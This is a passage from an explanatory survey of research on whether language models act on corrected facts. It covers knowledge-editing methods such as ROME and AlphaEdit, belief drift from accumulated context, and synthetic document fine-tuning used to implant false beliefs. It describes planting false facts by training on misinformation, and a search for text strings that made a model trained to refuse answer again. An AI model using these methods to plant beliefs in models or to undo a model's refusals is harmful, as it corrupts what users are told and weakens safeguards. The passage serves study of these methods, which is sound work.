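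In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared whether models recognize that they need a tool with whether they call one. They gave four small open models arithmetic problems with an optional calculator and factual questions with an optional search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the question at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' choices disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. In the two models they traced, a linear probe on the activations usually predicted correctly whether a tool was necessary. In most of the errors, the probe was right but the model still called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did.

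This makes a gap between recognition and action in STALE more plausible, but none of these tests involved a fact that changed. The probe may also have picked up on something as simple as the length of a sum, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model recognised its own limits. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches in arithmetic were unnecessary calculator calls, which many users would regard as sensible caution.

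### Checking a reply for outdated assumptions

Checking a reply before the user sees it might help when a model has the new fact but doesn't apply it, though Sun and He found that the obvious way of checking misses many problems. They had GPT-5.5 list what each draft reply assumed about the user and mark anything out of date. It identified the old fact in 88% of cases for direct questions, 100% for loaded questions and only 38% for planning tasks. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure for planning tasks to 13%.

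Planning tasks are harder to check because a draft can rely on an outdated fact without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may still suit Seattle without naming the city. Sun and He therefore built a system that starts from the user's history instead of the draft. A model proposes a list of facts that have changed, giving the old value and the new value of each, with a quotation to support each value. Ordinary code checks that each quotation comes from a single entry in memory and that the quotation for the new value is later than the one for the old value. The system then compares the draft with each new value, whether or not the draft mentions it, and rewrites the draft if they conflict.

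With the full STALE histories and Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 0.736. An earlier version, which also checked and rewrote replies, scored 0.686, and the same drafts scored 0.395 with no repair. The newer system was better at acting on new facts, with the pass rate rising from 66% to 78% on planning tasks and from 66% to 71% on loaded questions, but it did not report those facts any better, as the pass rate on direct questions slipped from 73.5% to 71.5%.

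The newer version also used more evidence and more calls to a model, either of which might have raised the score. Sun and He tested this with a control that had the same evidence, rewriting step and number of calls but no list of changes. It scored 0.692, so nearly all of the gain came from listing what had changed. The check on quotations and dates contributed little, since skipping it in a test on 100 scenarios left the score about the same. GPT-5.5 did the grading as well as some of the repair work, but a Gemini model that had no part in the repairs found almost the same improvement. (A score of 0.879 in the same paper comes from a version that could see all three questions together, including the one that names the old fact, so it isn't comparable.)

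The full system rewrote 80% of replies in which nothing was out of date, mostly by adding questions for the user that graders judged unnecessary. A version that made only definite repairs rewrote 3% of these replies and scored 0.723. On a harder set of 120 scenarios written by Claude, the full system's repairs didn't improve accuracy.

### Stated positions and choices

The STALE scores compare a model's answers with the right ones. Another approach is to change a model's context and see whether its statements and choices change together. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's position on an issue before and after an activity that filled its context. Some models debated another model or faced ten rounds of persuasion about a moral dilemma or a risky request. Others read long political texts or researched them online.

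Geng and colleagues tested the model's stated positions by having it pick one of two opposing statements. To test its behaviour on political topics, they built small tasks in which a choice of tool action implies a stance. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint, where it can list pending applications, inspect one, and approve or deny entry. One applicant, a French business traveller, has no documents. The model denied entry, and the judge, GPT-5 mini, classified the decision as support for stricter immigration controls. The decision is weak evidence of that stance, since an official who favoured open borders might also turn away someone without papers. A change in the model's decision after reading would be more informative than the decision itself.

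The debate and persuasion results seem to rely on a weaker measure of behaviour. The paper's example for moral dilemmas is closer to a second question than to an action, because the model has no tools and has to say what it would decide as a city official if street artists lacked a permit for loudspeakers.

| Model | Debate: stated / behaviour | Persuasion: stated / behaviour | Reading: stated / behaviour | Research: stated / behaviour |
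|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

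The figures are the percentages of positions and choices that changed. In debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often. If both were measured on every item, Claude changed its behaviour but not its stated position on at least 15% of items. The table has no rate for models asked twice with nothing in between, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

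If a model changes its stated position on 40 of 100 issues and its behaviour on 40, these could be the same 40 issues or entirely different ones, so equal percentages don't show that statements and behaviour changed together. GPT-5's two figures for debate add up to less than 100%, so they don't guarantee that it changed both its statement and its behaviour on even one issue. For persuasion they add up to 116%, so it must have changed both on at least 16% of issues. Claude Sonnet 4's figures for reading, 18.4% and 17.8%, are nearly equal but don't establish any overlap. A tester needs the results for each issue, including the direction of each change. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that a model can deny any change in its position while making different choices. The averages fit that description but can't show how often it happens.

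When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues suggest that longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt its actions, and that actions also depend on task demands and safety constraints.

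A single degree of belief could produce the same pattern if statements and actions have different cut-offs, as the questions in Smolin and Wilder's main analysis did. Suppose a model starts out 80% in favour of letting the artists perform, stops endorsing the performance when its support falls below 50%, and refuses permission only below 30%. If the arguments lower its support to 45% after two rounds and 25% after eight, its statement changes long before its decision. Stated positions can also look settled because most of those that were going to change have already changed. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but under all of them, a tester who stops when a model's stated position has settled may miss later changes in what it does.

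Nobody in these experiments withdrew a claim, but Geng and colleagues did mask up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political topic before Grok 4 read the texts. After the model read conservative texts, its stated positions still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases, about as often as with nothing masked. The overall slant of a text may influence a model even when the most relevant sentences are gone, so correcting those sentences one by one might not undo the effect.

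### False facts learned in training

All these facts came from the model's context. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested facts stored in a model's weights. They trained eight open models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each false capital 1,000 times. They also trained matching models on the same number of true sentences. They then checked whether the false capitals affected a simple decision.

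The decision was a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model never saw the full set of cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was one of four named cities. Each card had its own pattern of answers, and a fixed rule picked the card whose pattern was closest to the model's, so the pick could change only if the model's answers did. Any two patterns differed in four places, so a single wrong answer couldn't change the result.

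When choosing only between the true and false capitals, models trained on false sentences preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, they picked it only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true sentences. The difference was largest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which picked the false capital 6.9% of the time after training on true sentences and 21.3% after training on false ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.1% and 2.8%.

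The gap had already appeared in the models' answers to single questions, so they weren't necessarily ignoring a belief when they decided. When a question put the true and false capitals in different groups, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false capital's group on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true sentences. Training had also left hundreds of true sentences about each capital in place. A model that strongly prefers a false answer when choosing between two names may favour it much less when the question takes another form.

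A right answer didn't guarantee a right decision either. With 500 repetitions instead of 1,000, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. For the smaller model, those 15 apparently unaffected cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital.

Tian and Rizoiu then trained some of the models on the true capitals again. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the earlier training had replaced every true sentence about the chosen capitals with a false one. After the correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons but won 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals won 88.4% after the same correction.

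Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, the correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question, rather than left them relying on the old claim. Before the correction, the falsely trained models had won 81% to 94% of their games. Afterwards, they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, far fewer than chance would produce, and answered yes about equally often whether yes was right or wrong. The result comes from three runs of one small model. When the false training had left the true sentences in place, correction did much less harm, and the models still won 82.7% of their games.

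A second experiment used real misinformation and did find that models could repeat a false story without its exact details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on the posts and asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the number 183, while others put it at 13 or 133.

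With further training, replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. But when Tian and Rizoiu applied a simple rule based on whether the number was above 50 or above 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because the models now gave other numbers that were also too high. Models trained on neutral text also drifted upwards, so the posts don't account for the whole rise. Putting the correct legal categories in the prompt removed the claim about arson arrests from all 12 answers tested, although three still gave the wrong number of charges.

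## Knowledge editing and the return of the old fact

Tian and Rizoiu changed facts in a model's weights by training it on many sentences. Knowledge editing is a more direct method that calculates a small change to the weights, which should replace one fact and leave the others unchanged. It adds nothing to the context.

### How an edit works

A language model passes text through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, attention draws on earlier tokens and a *feed-forward* part processes each token separately. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats one matrix of weights in a feed-forward part as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a subject, and its value is the vector the matrix returns for that key.

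Suppose an editor wants a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". ROME takes four steps:

1. *Find the layer.* The editor scrambles the model's representation of the name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one token and one layer at a time to see which of them bring "French" back. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects at the last token of the subject ("Darrieux"), in the middle layers.
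2. *Read the key.* The key k\* is the vector that enters the chosen matrix at that token, averaged over several opening texts.
3. *Find the new value.* A search by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains models, finds a vector v\* that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the matrix's output.
4. *Change the matrix.* The new matrix has to return v\* for k\* and nearly the same values as before for other keys.

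The solution to the last step is:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from ordinary text, so C measures how strongly those keys point in each direction. The superscripts ⁻¹ and ᵀ mean inverse and transpose. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, as required. The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it is *rank-one*, the simplest kind of low-rank change.

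For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* of the full change. Suppose keys have two components and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so that ordinary text uses the first component far more. If k\* is (1, 1), the edit moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by 1% of the full change and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 99%. The edit therefore acts mostly along directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

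MEMIT, a 2023 successor, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe most later methods as variants of one problem, which in squared form is to choose the change Δ that minimises:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

K₁ contains the keys of the edited facts, V₁ contains their new values, and K₀ contains the keys to protect. The number λ is the weight given to protection. When one fact is edited in one layer, the solution approaches ROME's as λ goes to zero.

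AlphaEdit, first released in 2024, makes the protection a strict condition. It calculates a matrix P that removes from a key every direction that the protected keys use, so that PK₀ = 0, and then applies ΔP instead of Δ. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the protected outputs don't change. The remaining directions are called the *null space*. If ordinary text in the example never used the second component, P would turn (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the output for (1, 0) would stay the same. In practice, AlphaEdit also includes directions in the null space that the protected keys almost never use.

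These formulas protect facts outside the list of edits, including those that should change with the edited one. If a model has stored a separate fact about Darrieux's French-speaking childhood, the calculation does not mark it for revision.

### The usual scores

Researchers usually report three scores. *Success*, or efficacy, tests the edited prompt, and *paraphrase* tests a reworded version. *Specificity*, or locality, tests prompts about other subjects, whose answers should stay the same. On CounterFact, a set of invented facts published with ROME, an edit normally counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one after the prompt. A model that gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 2% and the old answer, "French", 1% passes, even if it would most likely say something else. Other tests require the exact answer but use *teacher forcing*,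 which supplies the earlier tokens of the right answer while checking the later ones.

A model could do well on all three scores by producing "English" whenever a prompt about language mentions Darrieux. "English" is never the wrong answer to the scored questions about her language, and no question tests what else would follow if she were a native English speaker.

Two benchmarks from 2023 added tests of an edit's consequences. Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, which checks whether an edit changes the related facts it should and leaves the rest alone. If an edit makes Jack the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, which asks questions that chain several facts together.

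Suppose a model learned in training that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, and an edit changes this to Rishi Sunak. If someone then asks who is married to the British prime minister, the answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. A model that already knew about Sunak's marriage can answer by combining that fact with the edited one. Zhong and colleagues found that edited models usually recalled the new fact but failed badly on questions that required combining it with others. In both studies, methods that put the new fact into the prompt did better than methods that changed the weights.

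### Negation and true-or-false questions

A model can fail a chained question because it reasons poorly, so Liu and colleagues tried simpler tests. They used nine methods to edit two small open models, making 2,000 edits from each of four test sets. They added "not" to the prompt, or asked whether the new statement was true. The table gives their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT.

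| Test set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Judges the new statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

On CounterFact, the model completed the sentence with the new answer 93% of the time but agreed with the completed sentence only 37% of the time. The tiny model that Hase and colleagues edited also did not treat its new sentence as true.

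Liu and colleagues also edited models with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". After such edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B still completed the plain CounterFact sentences with the negated answer 81.5% of the time. Part of the explanation is that ROME and its successors compute the key from the activations at the end of the subject, here "Darrieux". The edited models process text from left to right, so those activations are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and the two opposite edits have the same key.

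Liu and colleagues conclude that editing finds shortcuts from a name to an answer, much as an attacker can find a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The true-or-false results support this better than the negation results do. Language models often handle negation badly even for facts learned in ordinary training, and the main results don't show how often the unedited models complete "is not" with such a fact. Wiki-Counterfact is also an exception to the general collapse. On Llama 3 8B, every method gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of its negated prompts, although direct success was lower there too.

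### Superficial editing

The old answer can also come back when a prompt mentions it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but reverts to the old one when a short text is added. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Llama 3 8B then gives the new answer to the plain prompt, but names Biden again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before it.

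They tried a question of this kind, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. AlphaEdit had a perfect success score on the plain CounterFact prompts, but Llama 3 8B edited with it still returned to the original answer in 73% of cases after the summary, 68% after the repetition and 35% after the question. With MEMIT, the figures were 53%, 40% and 37%.

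These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND to revert. The added texts also contain the old answer, so some of the effect may come from the model copying it, as in Tran's experiments. A fair comparison would repeat a wrong answer before asking the model about a fact it learned in ordinary training.

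Xie and colleagues traced the reversal through the model by converting its intermediate activations into word probabilities. In the earlier layers, the added text made the new answer less probable at the last token of the subject, but the old answer did not become more probable than the new one. In later layers, certain *attention heads*, the units that carry information between tokens, brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word.

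In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, switching off the most active of these heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore cause part of the effect, but the old answer stayed ahead without them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the heads retrieved the old fact from the weights or copied it from the added text. A smaller test by Xie and colleagues is more suggestive. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to stop answering questions about certain topics, then searched for strings of text that made it answer again. Removing selected components of similar heads cut the old answer's average probability from 54% to 29%.

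### Deducing the old fact

An edited model can return to the old answer even when nobody mentions it, because other facts in the model still imply it. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit got a perfect success score, but the model still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 chains of questions that led from Harry to Hogwarts before the edit, 80 still led there afterwards.

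Their score for this is *indirect fact recovery*. For a chain i with nᵢ questions, let Rᵢ be the product of the rates at which the model gave the original answers before the edit, and R′ᵢ the same product afterwards. Then:

recovery = Σ (R′ᵢ/Rᵢ)/√nᵢ ÷ Σ 1/√nᵢ

The sums run over all chains that worked before the edit, and the square roots give short chains more weight. If a model always gave both original answers in a two-question chain and now gives them 80% and 90% of the time, the chain scores 0.72. A second score, *preservation*, measures how well the model keeps related facts whose subject is not the edited one. On the full benchmark of 1,406 chains, Llama 3 8B scored as follows:

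| Method | Direct success | Recovery of old fact (lower is better) | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| PRUNE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| ROME | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

ROME and PRUNE, which limits changes to the weights over many edits, made the old facts much harder to recover, but the edited models also lost about 30% of the related knowledge. Recovering an old fact through a chain of related facts fails if any one of them is missing, so a low recovery score can result from either damage or a proper update.

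It is also unclear which related fact should change. A reader who learns that Harry went to Ilvermorny might conclude that he was not in Gryffindor, or that Gryffindor is a house at Ilvermorny. Baser and colleagues' preservation score favours the first conclusion, because it penalises changes to facts about Gryffindor but not to facts about Harry. Hase and colleagues' objection that a new fact rarely settles what else should change applies here, but a consistent model would still have to give up either Harry's place in Gryffindor or Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts.

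### Edits in models that reason first

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to recall facts that an edit left unchanged. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their answers freely, without teacher forcing. After a single edit from ZsRE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, gave the new answer 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. Two methods that put the new fact into the prompt reached 85% and 94% under the same limit on reply length, so the limit doesn't explain the low scores.

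One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The model began with Dagobert, wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I, which is neither the new answer nor the old one. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have shifted the model toward Frankish kings without making it settle on the right one. Another edit put the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation, Hornax. The model reconciled the new fact with the old one by claiming that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, and it answered "Hercules", the real constellation.

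Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, found a similar conflict in models that reason about images. In their example, an edit is meant to make the model identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit appears to work almost perfectly. But when the model writes freely, it identifies the Mexican library in its trace and rejects the new claim.

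Huang and colleagues put the new fact in each model's prompt and asked about a different photograph of the same subject. Vision-R1, which reasons before answering, passed 57% of the time when the image was compatible with the fact and 11% when it was not. LLaVA-1.5, which answers directly, passed 99.7% and 92.3% of the time in the same two cases. Reasoning seems to have made Vision-R1 more likely to detect the contradiction between image and fact, but the models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

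A model can fail this test for reasons other than a failure to update. A model shown a recognisable library can reasonably reject the claim that the library is somewhere else. The score also requires the trace to base the answer on the new fact, so a model that gave the new answer as existing knowledge would fail.

Some editing methods left little reasoning to examine. Vision-R1 normally separates its reasoning from its answer, but none of its replies kept that format after fine-tuning on the new fact, whether the fine-tuning updated all the weights or only a small add-on. Huang and colleagues think these changes disturbed activations that later layers depended on.

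### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The table shows the success rate (%) for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after training on unrelated commonsense questions. *LoRA* trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, while full fine-tuning can change every weight.

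| Model and method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger feed-forward matrices help its edits survive, but three old models are too few to test that. Edits were usually more fragile when there were more of them. Fine-tuning GPT-J with LoRA cut the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits from 99% to 89%, and that of 10,000 edits from 97% to 67%.

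AlphaEdit often lost more of its edits than MEMIT did, possibly because it confines them to null-space directions to avoid disturbing other facts. Ordinary text makes little use of these directions, so later training can alter them without a penalty. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and at 1,000 edits in GPT-J the two methods did equally well.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edited facts generally faded more during further training than facts from the model's original training, by an amount that depended on the editing method and the kind of training. They tested 50 edited facts and 100 original facts, mainly in GPT-2 XL, and removed text related to those facts from the later training data. Editing itself cut the share of original facts the model could recall from 100% to about 80%, and the share stayed there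 after further training.

The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how durable the fact was. Just after a ROME edit, the model gave the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts that lasted better. Wen and Zhang think ordinary facts are more durable because the model learned them from many different wordings. Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to reproduce that variety. The edited facts were also false and so conflicted with the rest of what the model had learned about their subjects, so an edit that inserts a true fact might last longer.

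An edit that fades doesn't necessarily restore the old fact. Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on new data. The probability of "Apple" started at 99% and fell to 30% before the model had gone through half the data. After two passes, the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. The other lost edits they tracked usually drifted to a related word too. Cheng and colleagues edited a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and the model's answer later changed to London. A test that checked only for a return to "Paris" would miss the loss of that edit.

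The two studies had different results on whether leaving the edited layers untrained protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edits faded most when they trained the five layers centred on the edited one, and less when they trained five layers elsewhere. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as ordinary ones. Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, and the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits still fell from 100% to 60%. Wen and Zhang made their edits one at a time in a single layer, whereas AlphaEdit spreads many edits over several layers. Freezing the edited layers may therefore protect a single edit better than a large batch.

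### Which methods hold up

Some of the worst results come from demanding conditions. When He and colleagues applied every edit in a test set one after another, most methods that change the weights, including ROME and MEMIT, scored close to zero. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT in batches of 100 and added earlier edits to the facts that each new batch had to protect. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B still gave the new answer to 98% of the plain CounterFact prompts. The two tests also used different scoring, but performance clearly does not have to collapse after many edits.

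AlphaEdit also preserves a model's general abilities, as it was mathematically designed to do. The small DeepSeek model averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before editing, 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, and zero after 100 ROME edits.

The best results on consequences come from methods that don't change the model's weights. One of them, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), stores corrections as text, retrieves those relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. He and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the full ZsRE set. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

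| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Aliases, reversals and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| SCR (retrieved text) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 |
| Right text always supplied (ICE) | 74.8 | 72.8 | 53.8 |

AlphaEdit taught the model most of the new facts and very little of what followed from them. But even with the right text in the prompt, the model answered only about half of the harder questions correctly. So a better edit would not fix all the failures on consequences, because some come from the limits of a small model.

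Training can make models better at using retrieved corrections. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trained three open models to reason step by step from a supplied fact, first on worked examples and then with rewards for correct answers. The system scored 89% on paraphrases with a store of 20,000 to 30,000 facts. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way, and it passed 97% of the tests in which the image contradicted the new fact. Part of its reward depended on identifying the contradiction and following the supplied claim anyway. This makes the model more likely to follow stored corrections, so its accuracy depends more on those corrections being right.

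Retrieval leaves the old fact in the weights, so the correction works only when the system finds it. Huang and colleagues tested their system on news and encyclopedia images unlike its training data. It answered 87% of questions correctly when the researchers supplied the right fact and 70% when it had to search for the fact itself.

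## Tests of how deeply implanted facts are believed

Knowledge editing tends to teach a model a statement but few of its implications. Models learn ordinary facts from many texts that take those facts for granted, and *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) imitates this. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that presuppose a chosen fact, then train another model on them.

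In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models believe facts implanted in this way. Most of the facts were false and contradicted something the model already knew. Implanting such a fact is like correcting the model, except that the new claim is false and the old one is true. The experiments therefore show how completely training can replace one claim with another.

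They measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, by three criteria:

- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps the fact when it scrutinises its own answer, reasons for longer or faces a critic.
- *Internal representation*: the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

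The 24 facts fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| False version of an earlier event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
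| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in three ways. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each story into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

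Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Varying the documents made little difference to direct answers but greatly increased the model's use of the fact in indirect tasks.

### Cakes at 450 °F

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). A direct question would show only that the model can repeat this, so Slocum and colleagues also set three kinds of indirect test:

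- *A practical task.* The model writes code for a smart oven, which may need a temperature for cakes.
- *An indirect question.* The model advises on heat safety in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would call for more caution.
- *A Fermi estimate*, or rough calculation from guessed quantities. The model estimates how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner, which would raise the figure.

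In an example from Slocum and colleagues, the model trained with SDF based its Fermi estimate on 450 °F. Across the 24 facts, prompted models and SDF models generally used the facts they had been given, although both did worse on practical tasks involving egregious facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed all three tests. The results for events after the training cutoff are less informative because the unmodified model already found many of the false versions plausible.

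Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply matched the false story or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous replies. For Fermi estimates, the judge had to find specific details from one of the stories. A model could therefore give a higher maintenance budget because of the false temperature, but its reply would not be counted if it never mentioned the temperature.

A model can also mention a fact that hardly affects its answer. Another implanted falsehood was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. The models had to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology. The SDF model cited the invented effect and arrived at $66 million, including research income. The prompted model cited it too but arrived at $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which didn't mention it. Each figure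 comes from a single reply, so the gap may be due to chance. A three-arm test would compare the estimates themselves over many runs.

### Use without belief

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. In one test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In others, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, or defend the fact over four turns against Claude Sonnet 4.

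Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but when unchallenged, both the prompted model and the SDF model said it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the SDF model gave the same answer, while the prompted model said voters had rejected the amendment. When asked to find errors, the prompted model added that 59% had voted against it, so it had been able to recall the true result from the start.

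For most of the facts, prompted models used the fact in code, advice and estimates but often dropped it when challenged, whereas SDF models usually kept it. So a model's use of a claim doesn't establish that the model believes it. Even if a model uses a corrected fact in several tasks, it may return to the old claim when someone questions the new one.

The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* had drawn a stronger conclusion from earlier tests of SDF, arguing that it counts against a test as a measure of belief if a model can score well simply because the false fact is in its prompt. Adding challenges partly answers this objection, since models that are only prompted with the fact then score lower.

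However, the challenge favors SDF over prompting. A prompted model has one version of events in its prompt and another in its weights, and an instruction to answer according to what it "actually" believes suggests that it should ignore the prompt. An SDF model has no such text to ignore. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some prompts may really change what a model believes. A model that gives up a claim on request may still have believed it, just as a person can believe a witness until someone says the witness is unreliable.

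In the Kansas example from the debates, the prompted model apologised and conceded that its account was "problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed.

### A law the model uses and rejects

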